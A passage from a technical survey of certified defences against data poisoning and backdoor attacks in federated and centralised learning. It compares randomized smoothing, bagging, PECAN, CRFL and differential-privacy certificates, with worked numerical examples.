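Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the shift, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. "Car" therefore remains the most likely label if ‖δ‖ is less than the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64, and the probability of "car" is still at least 61% after a shift of 0.5. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers p.

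### The worst case as a hypothesis test

The proof uses no information about f except p. Among all classifiers that output "car" with probability p before the attack, it finds the one for which the attack reduces that probability the most.

The same argument works when the random object is a training set instead of a picture. *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2022) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The training set contains two one-pixel pictures, each either black or white. The server draws one of them at random, flips its pixel with a probability of 20%, and trains on the result. The attacker has switched the pixel of picture 2.

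| What the server trains on | Probability, honest data | Probability, poisoned data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 2 with its honest pixel | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Picture 1, either pixel value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Picture 2 with the switched pixel | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1/4 |

Suppose the trained model answers "car" with probability 0.95 when the data are honest. In the worst case, these answers come from the outcomes that the attack makes rarer. To find that case, take the outcomes in order of their ratio until they add up to 0.95:

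1. Picture 2 with its honest pixel accounts for 0.4, which shrinks to 0.1 after the attack.
2. Picture 1 accounts for another 0.5, which stays at 0.5.
3. The remaining 0.05 comes from picture 2 with the switched pixel and grows to 0.2.

The total after the attack is 0.8, so the prediction is still "car" whatever the learner does. If the probability had been 0.8 before the attack, the attack could have lowered it to 0.5, and the prediction would not be certified.

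This ordering comes from hypothesis testing. Suppose someone sees one outcome and must decide whether the data are honest or poisoned. Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. A learner that answers "car" on honest-looking data and "bird" on poisoned-looking data is also performing a test, so it cannot separate the two cases better than the likelihood-ratio test does. With Gaussian noise, the ratio falls steadily as the outcome moves in the direction of the shift. The worst classifier therefore answers "car" on one side of a flat boundary, which leads to the formula with Φ.

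### Training on noisy copies of the data

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, apply Gaussian noise to the whole training set. Their method makes many noisy copies of the set, trains a model on each, and combines the models' outputs. If the attacker adds patterns δ₁, …, δₘ to m training pictures, the prediction stays the same as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δₘ‖²) < R.

The radius R has the same form as for a single picture, but p is now the probability that a model trained on a noisy copy of the training data gives the leading label.

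This is fixed-input robustness, but the noise covers only the images, so the comparison is with a training set that lacks the patterns and still has the attacker's labels. The certificate therefore rules out an effect from the square in the training data but not from the wrong labels.

Each model trains on all the data, so the data utilisation ratio is 1, but the noise needed is large. With an error probability of 0.001, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 2.5σ with 1,000 models and 3.2σ with 10,000. Turning a 3×3 square from black to white in m pictures is a change of length 3√m. Even if σ is 1, which is the full range from black to white, a unanimous vote of 10,000 models certifies robustness to changing one picture this way, but not two.

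Weber and colleagues can calculate the vote exactly for nearest-neighbour classifiers, without sampling noise. For neural networks, they list the computation needed to train many models as a limitation.

A certificate that limits the total size of the changes is of no use against a malicious client that can rewrite all its data. Suppose the client holds 2,400 CIFAR-10 pictures, each with 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1. Replacing them all can change the data by an L2 distance of up to about 2,700. To certify against a change that large, even with 10,000 models that all give the same prediction, σ would have to be about 850 times the range of a pixel, and a model could learn nothing from pictures with that much noise. The certificate also does not cover a client that sends an arbitrary update.

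### Noise on the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, consider an attacker who changes only labels. With two classes, the smoothed method flips each training label with probability q before training. If the leading label then has probability p, the certificate covers m changed labels as long as

m ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

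With p = 0.99, flipping 10% of the labels certifies no robustness, while flipping 40% certifies robustness to 19 changed labels. The noise has to be strong because each label is a single yes-or-no value, and weak noise usually leaves the attacker's label in place.

Sampling also limits the certificate. Even if all 10,000 models agree, their vote shows only that p is at least 0.9993, which certifies the prediction against 36 changed labels at q = 0.4. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this limit by using linear least-squares classification, for which they can bound p mathematically. The certificate then has no chance of error and doesn't require training thousands of models.

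On Dogfish, a two-class task built from ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy was 81.3% against an attacker who could bring an undefended classifier below 1%. With no attack, the method reduced accuracy on the digits 1 and 7 from 99.1% to 94.5%. The classifier can use features from a pretrained network. Like the earlier label-only certificates, this one does not cover malicious clients.

### Random samples with random flips

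BagFlip combines bagging with noise to certify joint robustness. It trains and tests each model as follows:

1. The server draws k records at random, with replacement.
2. It keeps each feature of these records with probability ρ and otherwise changes it to another value at random. If the attacker can change labels, the server flips them in the same way.
3. It trains a model on the result and uses it to classify a copy of the test input with randomly flipped features.

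The certificate covers attacks that poison a limited number of records, changing at most s values in each, and that change at most s features of the test input. A small sample contains few poisoned records, and the random flips help hide the changes in those few.

There are too many possible noisy samples to list their ratios one by one, but a sample's ratio depends only on how many more values it shares with the honest data than with the poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues therefore group samples by this difference and by the number of poisoned records they contain. They also ignore samples with improbably many poisoned records and subtract the resulting error from the guarantee. This reduced the preparation time on MNIST from 85 hours to 2. Training 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor.

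The table compares BagFlip with the published results for RAB on two-class tasks. The attacker can change one pixel in each poisoned image and one in the test image. BagFlip keeps each value with 70% probability.

| Task | Training pictures poisoned (%) | Certified accuracy, RAB (%) | Certified accuracy, BagFlip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1 | 0 | 74.4 | 98.0 |
| Digits 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 95.8 |
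| Digits 0 and 1 | 3.0 | 0 | 91.9 |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0 | 0 | 41.0 |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.1 | 0 | 34.6 |
| Aeroplanes and birds | 0.2 | 0 | 29.2 |

The certificate must cover the one-pixel trigger even when no training picture is poisoned. On aeroplanes and birds, this requirement alone lowers BagFlip's accuracy from 71.7% without certification to 41.0% with it. BagFlip also certified some predictions on all ten MNIST digits and on Contagio, a malware dataset. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset and on EMBER, a harder malware dataset, it could tolerate almost no poisoned records when the attacker also used a trigger.

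The results were better when the test input stayed clean. On EMBER, with 0.2% of the training records poisoned in one feature each, BagFlip certified 57.4% accuracy and plain bagging certified none. But when the attacker could rewrite the poisoned records completely, which is closest to what a malicious client can do, bagging did better on MNIST at every level of poisoning up to its limit. The noise only made the models less accurate there, though on EMBER BagFlip still had an advantage at the highest levels of poisoning.

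### Separate groups with certified models

A probabilistic certificate such as BagFlip's holds for a fixed number of predictions, after which the server has to train a new set of models. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) avoids this by replacing the noise with a deterministic proof for each model. It splits the training records into disjoint parts and trains one network on each. For each test input, it then uses CROWN-IBP, an existing verification method, to try to prove that each network's label stays the same under every trigger up to a chosen size. Networks without a proof abstain.

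Let N₁ be the number of networks with a proof for the leading label, N₂ the number with a proof for the runner-up, and N₃ the number that abstain. The certified number of added or removed records is

⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. This is the formula for a plain vote, except that the trigger may also make every abstaining network vote for the runner-up.

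Suppose 16 of 21 networks have a proof for "car", 3 have one for "bird", and 2 abstain. If "car" wins ties, the prediction tolerates five added or removed records together with any trigger of the chosen size. If the 18 networks without a proof for "bird" all answered "car" in a plain vote, that vote would certify the prediction against seven added or removed records, but not against the trigger.

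Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMBER and found that it matched or outperformed BagFlip and computed certificates in seconds instead of hours. They also tested it against two known attacks, BadNets and XBA. BadNets puts patches on pictures, and PECAN reduced its average success rate from 90.24% to 0.67%. XBA gives harmless programs in the training data certain feature values and later gives malware the same values, so that the malware passes as harmless. PECAN reduced XBA's success rate from 66.37% to 2.19%. Existing defences without certificates failed against the attack when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

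If the server hashes user IDs instead of records, as in FLCert-D, the same formula gives the number of malicious clients tolerated when the test input also contains a trigger. The limit on r/n for separate groups still applies. The published experiments count records, so they do not show how many networks would abstain if each were trained on only a few clients' data.

### Four separate limits on the attacker

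BagFlip uses one kind of noise and sets the same limit on changes to each training record and to the test input. The framework that Rose and Oprea published in October 2026 instead describes an attack by four separate limits:

- the number of training records the attacker replaces
- the change to the features of each replaced record
- the change to its label
- the change to the test input

The attacker cannot add or remove records. The server draws a random sample and adds noise to the sample's features and labels and to the test input. It can use different kinds of noise for features and labels.

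To certify a prediction, the framework bounds the difference between the distributions of the noisy data with and without the attack. It uses f-divergences, which average a convex function f of the probability ratio. The most useful are the hockey-stick divergences. For a factor β of at least 1, the hockey-stick divergence is the most by which any event's probability under attack can exceed β times its probability without the attack. Exact values of these divergences for all such β give the best certificate possible from the vote probabilities alone.

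The framework bounds the effect of each kind of noise separately and then combines the bounds. In one of Rose and Oprea's MNIST settings, each sample contains 100 pictures drawn from 60,000, and σ = 0.5. Suppose an attacker moves 600 pictures by a distance of 1 each without changing their labels. If a sample contains s of these pictures, the attack shifts it by √s and changes the probability of any answer by at most 2Φ(√s) − 1, which is the hockey-stick divergence for β = 1.

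| Poisoned pictures in the sample | Probability (%) | Largest change with noise | Largest change without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 37.0 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 4 or more | 1.8 | 0.96 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The leading label can lose at most the weighted average, and the runner-up can gain at most the same amount, so the gap between them must exceed 0.96 with noise and 1.27 without it. A nearly unanimous vote can meet only the first threshold. If the attacker can also move the test picture by 1, the total shift becomes √(s + 1), and even a sample with no poisoned pictures contributes 0.68 to the average. Defending against a trigger therefore requires stronger noise.

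The framework reproduces earlier certificates besides the one for bagging. With discrete flips, it gives BagFlip's certificate, and with Gaussian noise on the full training set, it gives RAB's. For label flips, it gives a tighter certificate than Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula, but the server must train an ensemble to estimate the probabilities. Rose and Oprea show that BagFlip's certificate allows for a learner that knows which records the server drew. Because real learners do not use this information, they may be more robust than the certificate indicates.

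### How much the noise gains

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST ensemble and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 ensemble. In the backdoor experiments, each MNIST model used 300 of the 60,000 images (0.5%), and each CIFAR-10 model used 1,000 of the 50,000 images (2%).

On the digits 1 and 7, their method certified more than 45% accuracy when the attacker had changed 2% of the training images and the test image, each by a length of at most 1. RAB certified nothing useful when more than 0.5% of the training images had been changed. RAB includes every poisoned image in every training set, so its noise must grow with the square root of the number of poisoned images. Their method trains on small random samples, which contain only a few poisoned images.

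The advantage over plain bagging depends on a tight limit on how much each image can change. On MNIST, noise clearly increased the number of poisoned images that the certificate could cover when the change to each image had a length of at most 1, but the advantage almost disappeared at a length of 2. Noise on the labels helped only in the two-class tasks, and plain bagging was always more accurate when there was no attack.

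### From records to clients

To certify robustness against malicious clients, the server would have to sample clients instead of records. It would also have to drop the limits on feature and label changes, since a malicious client can replace all of its data. Noise on the training data would therefore give no protection, and the certificate would have to treat every sample containing a malicious client as compromised, as the certificate for random groups does. Noise on the test input would still help, because the trigger can have a size limit.

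For disjoint groups, the framework already contains a suitable bound. It applies to a server that divides the records into N parts, trains a model on each, picks one of these models at random and adds noise to the test input. The theorem comes from *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, and Rose and Oprea derive it again by their own method. If the attacker can change m parts, the hockey-stick divergence is at most

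(m/N) × min(1, β) + (1 − m/N) × τ(β),

where τ(β) bounds the divergence caused by the trigger alone. If the server assigns clients to parts by their fixed IDs, k can replace m in the formula. With 20 groups and two malicious clients, the attacker controls at most a tenth of the random choices, and the noise on the test input limits the trigger's effect on the rest.

The server would train the 20 models once, without noise, and could reuse them for any number of test inputs. Unlike PECAN, this method does not need a way to verify the networks, but its guarantee has a small chance of error because the server estimates the probabilities from noisy copies of the input.

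Noise during training becomes useful again if the server limits how much each client can change the model, for example by clipping the client's updates before adding noise to the parameters.

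## Clipping and noise in the shared model

CRFL (Certifiably Robust Federated Learning) adds noise to the model's parameters rather than to the data. The server trains one shared model with all the clients, so the data utilisation ratio is 1 and there is no need to train hundreds of group models. However, CRFL's certificate covers a much narrower class of attacks than a certificate based on a vote among groups.

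### Training and voting

The clients train as in federated averaging. In each round of *CRFL*, the server then does the following:

1. It averages the clients' updates and adds the result to the current model, which gives new parameters w.
2. If w is longer than a limit ρ, the server shrinks it to length ρ. The clipped model is w / max(1, ‖w‖/ρ).
3. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and sends the noisy model to the clients for the next round.

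The server clips the shared model rather than each client's update, so a single client can still shift the average by any amount before clipping.

After the last round, the server clips the model and makes M noisy copies of it, which vote on every test input. It lowers the leading label's vote share by √(log(1/α)/(2M)) and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, this correction is 0.059. If the leading label's corrected share falls below the runner-up's, the server abstains. CRFL trains only one model, whereas RAB has to train all M because it adds noise to the training data.

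### The certified radius

The certificate limits the length of the change that attackers make to each poisoned record. If all k attackers behave alike, the prediction stays the same for every change shorter than

R = σ√D / (√2 × L × k × a × γ × τ × η × s × √c),

where D = −log(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²) measures the lead in the vote. The table explains the terms and gives their default values in the MNIST experiment. The two vote probabilities come from a numerical example in the same paper.

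| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p_A, p_B | Bounds on the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up | 0.7, 0.1 |
| σ | Noise level in the round of the attack | 0.01 |
| k | Number of attackers | 1 |
| a | Weight of one client in the average | 1/20 |
| γ | Factor by which attackers scale their updates | 10 |
| s | Poisoned share of each training batch | 5% |
| τ | Local training steps per round | 30 |
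| η | Learning rate | 0.001 |
| L | Most by which the gradient can change per unit of change in a record | 4.12 |
| c | Shrinking effect of later rounds | practically 1 |

With these values, R is 1.29. Doubling the number of attackers, the scaling or the poisoned share would halve R, while doubling the noise would double it if the vote stayed equally clear.

### From a changed picture to the vote

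The proof compares the poisoned training run with a hypothetical clean one. In the paper's experiments, the attacker adds a trigger of length 0.1.

1. Poisoning 5% of a batch changes its average gradient by at most s × L × 0.1, or 0.021.
2. Over 30 local steps, the attacker's model drifts from its clean counterpart by at most 2ητ times that amount, or 0.0012. This step requires a convex loss function and a small enough learning rate, because otherwise early differences could grow with each step.
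3. The attacker multiplies its update by 10 and the server divides it by 20, so the shared models differ by at most 0.0006.
4. The server adds noise. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, is Δ²/(2σ²) for two Gaussian distributions whose centres are Δ apart. Here it is at most 0.0019.
5. In later rounds, every client trains honestly in both runs. Processing two distributions in the same way cannot increase their divergence, and each round multiplies it by at most 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. The product of these factors is c.
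6. The vote keeps its winner as long as the divergence is at most D, which is 0.316 in the example.

The divergence grows with the square of the trigger's length, so the trigger could be almost 13 times as long before the divergence reached 0.316. This gives the radius of 1.29.

### What later rounds contribute

In theory, enough honest rounds after the attack reduce c to zero and make the radius infinite. If ρ is twice σ, 50 honest rounds reduce the divergence to about a tenth and roughly triple the radius. But the MNIST model has 7,840 weights, and noise of that strength would typically be 44 times as long as the clipped model.

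In the experiments, ρ is at least 200 times σ, and each factor differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. No feasible number of rounds would therefore change c noticeably, even with exact arithmetic. *CRFL* instead attributes the missing benefit to numerical problems in computing Φ.

The proof treats the noise in every round as random, but the server trains only once and redraws only the last round's noise for the vote. To estimate the probabilities in the proof, the server would have to repeat the whole training many times.

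For convex losses, an argument of our own closes most of this gap. We give the clean and poisoned runs the same noise in every training round. With a small enough learning rate, honest gradient steps, averaging and clipping never push two models further apart, so the final models differ by no more than they did right after the attack. The noise in the vote then gives the same formula, with c = 1 and σ set to the noise level of the final copies. The default experiments use 0.01 for both noise levels, so their radii stay the same. Under this argument, however, stronger noise during training alone no longer increases the radius.

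### Which attacks the certificate covers

The theorem applies to k clients who attack in the same round and train honestly in every other round. In the attack round, they may alter a share s of the records in each batch, each by less than R. They must then run the prescribed local training and may scale the result by γ. The server cannot observe k, s, γ or the round of the attack, so it has to assume values for them.

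Even within these limits, the guarantee leaves out two effects:

- The general theorem counts a changed label as part of the change to the record, but the formula used for L holds only if the label is the same in both runs. The experiments therefore certify against the trigger pattern and not against the wrong labels, as RAB does.
- In the imaginary clean run, the attackers also multiply their honest updates by γ. The certificate does not rule out that the scaling itself changes a prediction.

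The value of L is also doubtful. For logistic regression, *CRFL* derives L = √(2 + 2ρ + ρ²) by assuming that inputs have length at most 1, because each feature lies between 0 and 1. But an MNIST image has 784 features, and a typical digit has a length of about 9. Unless the images are rescaled, the same derivation gives L ≈ 28 instead of 4.12, and the radius falls to about a seventh of its size.

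Cao and colleagues object that this analysis covers one particular backdoor attack, and that a single malicious client can break the defence by choosing another. The theorem supports their objection. In the MNIST setting, if one client poisons all its pictures instead of 5%, even a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies certifies changes of at most 0.1, while replacing a picture can change it by up to 28. A client that sends an arbitrary update can move the model anywhere within the clipping limit, a distance of up to 600 times σ.

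*CRFL* justifies its method partly by its efficiency, since it keeps the standard training protocol, whereas voting needs many models. The paper also argues that its analysis extends to attacks repeated at a fixed frequency, by applying it to each attack period in turn. This seems feasible, but the paper does not work out the resulting radius. With c close to 1, the shifts from successive attacks would add up, so ten attacks would presumably cut the radius to about a tenth. The paper also suggests treating attacks with rare, mislabelled pictures as changes to whole records, but such changes would usually far exceed the radii above.

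Clipping could in principle support a guarantee against arbitrary updates in one round, because it keeps the clean and poisoned models within 2ρ of each other. By our calculation, if ρ were twice σ, about 51 honest rounds would reduce the divergence enough for a unanimous vote to be safe. The noise would again be 44 times as long as the model, and the server would have to redraw it every round.

### Experiments on three datasets

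*CRFL* tests logistic regression, which has a convex loss, on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten digits and letters in 47 classes) and LOAN, a set of 1.8 million loans whose repayment status the model predicts. The image data are IID, while the loans are divided by US state. Certified accuracy here means the share of test inputs classified correctly with a radius of at least r, which differs from the CA(k) of the voting methods.

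We calculated the last column of the next table from the published settings. It gives the radius for a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies, assuming that all clients have equal weight and that the published formula for L is right.

| Dataset | Clients | Scaling factor | Poisoned share of a batch (%) | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 10 | 5 | 1.99 |
| EMNIST | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 1.16 |
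| LOAN | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.52 |

All three limits are above 0.1, the trigger length used in the experiments, but below 3, the length of the white 3×3 square in the running example.

Certified radii shrank with more attackers, a larger poisoned share and stronger scaling, and grew with the number of clients, as the formula predicts. Stronger training noise increased the radii but lowered accuracy. Longer training raised certified accuracy but did not increase the largest radius, probably because better-trained models produce larger vote margins. Results on images with the trigger were similar to those on clean images.

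In a separate check on MNIST, the clean and poisoned models moved closer together after an attack in round 20, 40 or 60. Honest training seems to undo some of the damage, even though the formula barely accounts for this at these settings.

The radii became very large when the server used RFA, a robust aggregation rule that gives outlying updates less weight. *CRFL* therefore proposes using the radius to compare such rules. But the proof requires the honest clients' contributions to cancel between the runs with and without the attack. Under RFA, the attack also changes the honest clients' weights, so these contributions no longer cancel and the large radii are not proven.

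### Comparisons and attacks

Cao and colleagues compared CRFL with FLCert on their five datasets, using ρ = 15, σ = 0.01 and 1,000 noisy copies. With no malicious clients, CRFL had the higher certified accuracy. With one malicious client, they set CRFL's certified accuracy to zero, while that of FLCert-D, the version with separate groups, remained above zero. They set it to zero without attacking CRFL, because they assumed that a malicious client may change its data without limit, and no CRFL radius covers unlimited changes. The comparison also used neural networks, whose losses are not convex, so CRFL's theorem would not have applied even to a small trigger.

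Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested CRFL on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, with four malicious clients among 20. At a noise level of 0.001, their attack succeeded almost 100% of the time, while two older attacks failed on Tiny-ImageNet. When they raised the noise until the calculated radius covered the trigger in every round, CRFL stopped the attack in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy compared with plain federated averaging.

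These attacks lay outside the certified limits at both noise levels. At the lower level, the certified radius did not always cover the trigger. At the higher level it did, but the attackers acted in many rounds and the models were deep networks, and the theorem covers neither condition. The results therefore neither contradict nor confirm the theorem. The loss of accuracy is more informative because it shows how much the necessary noise can harm a realistic image model.

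*Sniper Backdoor* (2022) tested the final vote without the rest of the method. It used 1,000 noisy copies of networks for MNIST and EMNIST, with σ = 0.01. The attack success rate fell by less than one percentage point, so noise this weak evidently does not remove a backdoor by itself. The test left out clipping because only an honest server can enforce it, and the attack assumes a dishonest one.

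### Later work

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) also uses Gaussian noise and a certified radius. It tests its method, WPCRA, on loan applications with four malicious clients out of 20. WPCRA certified 99.7% of predictions at a chosen backdoor size and had a certified accuracy of 76.1%, compared with 95.1% and 73.0% for RFA. More noise again meant a larger radius and lower accuracy. The reported radii are 4.38 for WPCRA and −0.47 for RFA. A radius cannot be negative, so these figures are presumably on a different scale and cannot be compared with CRFL's.

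*FedGraM* (2025), which deals with attacks that degrade a model's overall performance, describes CRFL in its appendix but prints the clipping rule with the fraction inverted. As printed, the rule would shrink models with small norms and leave those with large norms unclipped. This may be only a misprint, but an experiment that used the printed rule would not test CRFL.

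## Certificates from differential privacy

In CRFL, the server clips only the combined model, so a single client can still move it far. If the server clips each client's update before adding noise, no client can move the model far in any round, whatever it sends. Engineers already train models this way to protect privacy, and the privacy guarantee also yields a certificate against malicious clients.

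### Privacy for records and for clients

Differential privacy limits how much one participant's data can change the output of a randomised algorithm. Let M be a training algorithm that uses random noise, and let D and D′ be two neighbouring datasets. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ.

When ε is small, someone who sees the model can hardly tell which of the two datasets produced it. δ is a small allowance for outcomes whose probabilities under the two datasets differ by more than a factor of e^ε.

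The strength of the guarantee depends on which datasets count as neighbours. Neighbouring datasets differ in one record under record-level privacy and in everything one client contributes under client-level privacy. Client-level privacy implies record-level privacy with the same ε, but converting a record-level guarantee to a client-level one multiplies ε by the number of records a client holds.

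Private federated averaging provides client-level privacy. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks m clients at random and sends them the current model.
2. It shrinks every update longer than a limit S to length S.
3. It adds up the clipped updates, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS to every coordinate, divides by m and applies the result to the model.

Each round adds to the privacy loss. With modern accounting methods, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and selecting clients at random reduces it further because each client misses most rounds. The accounting remains valid when clients react to earlier versions of the model, so it covers attackers who change their behaviour during training. As in CRFL, the data utilisation ratio is 1.

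### From privacy to robustness

Suppose that δ is zero and that a randomly trained model answers "car" with probability p_A and the runner-up, "bird", with probability p_B. If one client turns malicious, each probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε. A second malicious client can change the result by the same factor again, so k of them can change it by at most e^(kε). In the worst case, "car" falls to e^(−kε)p_A and "bird" rises to e^(kε)p_B. "Car" therefore stays ahead if

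p_A > e^(2kε) × p_B, or equivalently k < ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε).

With p_A = 0.90, p_B = 0.05 and ε = 0.5, the limit is ln 18, or 2.89, so the prediction tolerates two malicious clients. If two clients attack, "car" still has a probability of at least 0.33 and "bird" has at most 0.14. If three attack, the bounds become 0.20 and 0.22, so "bird" could win.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved the general version. With δ above zero, the prediction tolerates every k below

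K = (1/(2ε)) × ln[(p_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (p_B(e^ε − 1) + δ)].

They use the models' average confidence in each label, but the argument is the same. In the example, setting δ to 0.0029, as in their image experiments, lowers the limit only from 2.89 to 2.81.

The certificate covers malicious clients that replace their data, scale their updates or send arbitrary numbers in every round. It requires a trusted server, because the proof fails if the server skips the clipping or the noise. The guarantee applies to a fixed test input and does not cover changes to that input.

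### Why more noise first helps and then hurts

More noise lowers ε, which raises K if the probabilities stay the same. But noise also makes the models less accurate and moves p_A and p_B closer together. The invented figures below, with δ = 0, show both effects.

| ε | Leading label | Runner-up | Malicious clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3 |
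| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues found this pattern in three two-class tasks. Two of the tasks used images divided among 200 clients, one with the digits 0 and 1 and the other with the aeroplanes and birds of CIFAR-10. The third classified the sentiment of tweets from 805 accounts, with each account as a client. The largest certified numbers came at an ε of about 0.63 for the digits, 0.15 for CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for the tweets. CIFAR-10 needed heavy noise even though its models were pretrained on other photographs without privacy.

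On the digits, the best setting kept 97% accuracy without an attack and certified some predictions against about four malicious clients, or 2% of all clients. That number is close to the formula's maximum at these values of ε and δ, which is K = 4.5 when p_A = 1 and p_B = 0.

The certificate may cover even fewer malicious clients. The noise level is based on one client changing the sum of updates by at most S, which is correct if the client joins or leaves. A client that turns malicious replaces one update with another, and if the two point in opposite directions, the sum can change by as much as 2S. If ε was calculated for a client joining or leaving, each malicious client counts as two changes, and the certificate covers two clients instead of four.

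Uneven data reduced the certified numbers because it made the shared model less accurate. Results at the same ε varied with the clipping method, and no method was best on every dataset.

Better privacy accounting can improve the certificate without changing the model. For one record-level training method, Xie and colleagues accounted for the server's random selection of clients, which an earlier analysis had ignored. With a third of the clients taking part in each round, the calculated ε after 200 rounds fell from 2.70 to 0.87. If δ is negligible, this roughly triples K.

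### Certificates for poisoned records

The same formula applies to poisoned records if training has record-level privacy. In the version that Xie and colleagues tested, each client adds noise to its own training steps. The system's ε then equals that of its least private client, because each record belongs to only one client. However, the proof assumes that malicious clients tamper with their data but otherwise train as prescribed.

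With ten clients and an ε of about 0.4, the certificate on the two digits covered up to about 12 poisoned images. Each client held about 1,270 images, so the certificate could not cover even one fully malicious client. With client-level privacy at a similar ε, the certificate covered about five of 200 clients. The paper equates this with 1,250 poisoned images, which seems too high because five clients would hold only about 320 images of the two digits. Even so, client-level privacy covers far more poisoned data when a few clients hold all of it.

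### A limit on the attacker's success

A second certificate concerns the attack as a whole instead of individual predictions. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, such as the model's average loss on triggered images when the target label counts as correct. A successful backdoor makes this loss small. If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, k malicious clients can reduce it to no less than

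e^(−kε) × J.

With ε = 0.5, two malicious clients cannot reduce the cost below 37% of its original value, and a tenfold reduction takes at least five clients. In the experiments, a smaller ε always strengthened this guarantee, but the certificate for predictions weakened once the noise was too strong. Noise can also leave a model of little use, even if the model is hard to backdoor.

Xie and colleagues compared the bound with real attacks. The bound was close to the measured cost when there were few attackers or when they poisoned most of their data, but a gap remained when there were more attackers. Multiplying malicious updates by 50 or 100 made little difference because the server clipped them.

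### One certificate, many training runs

The probabilities p_A and p_B are taken over all the models that random training could produce, so a server that trains and deploys a single model gets a much weaker guarantee. In the example with two malicious clients, "car" remains the most likely answer, but its guaranteed probability is only 33%, so any one model may well be wrong.

To use the certificate, the server must train many models and average their outputs. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 for each estimate of certified accuracy. Every client must be available for all 1,000 training runs, whereas in FLCert-D each client helps train only one group model. The runs can take place in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the clients' total computation.

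In their main results, they treat the averages as exact. To guarantee each bound with 99% confidence, they lower p_A and raise p_B by √(ln(100)/(2M)), where M is the number of models. With 1,000 models, this correction is 0.048, and the prediction in the example still tolerates two malicious clients. With 100 models, the correction is 0.152, and the prediction tolerates only one.

The correction matters most for clear predictions. On the two digits, even if all 1,000 models agreed, K would be 2.3 at the best ε, down from 4.5. By our calculation, counting votes with the Clopper-Pearson method, as is done for randomly drawn groups, would raise K to 3.8.

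Repeated training also weakens privacy. Under basic accounting, 1,000 models with an ε of 0.63 each have a total ε of 630, which offers clients practically no protection if the server reveals all the models. The robustness proof still holds because it depends only on the privacy of each run. On CIFAR-10, about 70 models with a total ε of 10.15 were enough to certify some predictions against four malicious clients, but at a confidence level of only 80%.

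### Using the whole privacy profile

A training algorithm satisfies many combinations of ε and δ, and a certificate based on only one ignores the information in the others. The privacy profile δ(ε) gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. It consists of the same hockey-stick divergences that Rose and Oprea's framework uses.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* certifies a prediction if

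max e^(−ε)(p_A − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p_B − δ(ε)) > 1,

where each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is the lowest probability the leading label can have after the attack. The second is the lowest probability of any answer other than the runner-up.

Negative values allow the proof to limit how much the probability of wrong answers can rise, as well as how much the probability of right ones can fall. In the earlier example, the models give an answer other than "car" with probability 0.10. Three malicious clients can multiply this by at most e^1.5, to about 0.45, so the probability of "car" remains at least 0.55. The prediction therefore tolerates three malicious clients instead of two.

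The gain can be larger when δ is not zero. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, every client takes part in every round, and the guarantee at one point of the profile is ε = 0.63 with δ = 0.0029. If p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, the formula of Xie and colleagues gives a limit of three. By our calculation, the full profile gives a limit of seven for the same training.

### Tighter limits for private gradient descent

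The 2026 paper applies this method to private gradient descent on a central dataset. At every step, the trainer draws a random batch, clips each record's gradient and adds noise to the sum. If an attacker adds or removes R records in total, the number added can be anything from 0 to R. The paper certifies these R + 1 cases separately, which gives a stronger result than one bound for all of them. The result is also the best possible for a proof that uses only the vote probabilities.

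The paper corrects an error in Liu, Cullen and colleagues' earlier certificate (2023) for the same algorithm. Their proof assumed that the poisoned records in a batch could together shift the sum by no more than a single record could, but each record can contribute a full clipping length. According to the 2026 paper, its analysis still certifies higher accuracy than the earlier one.

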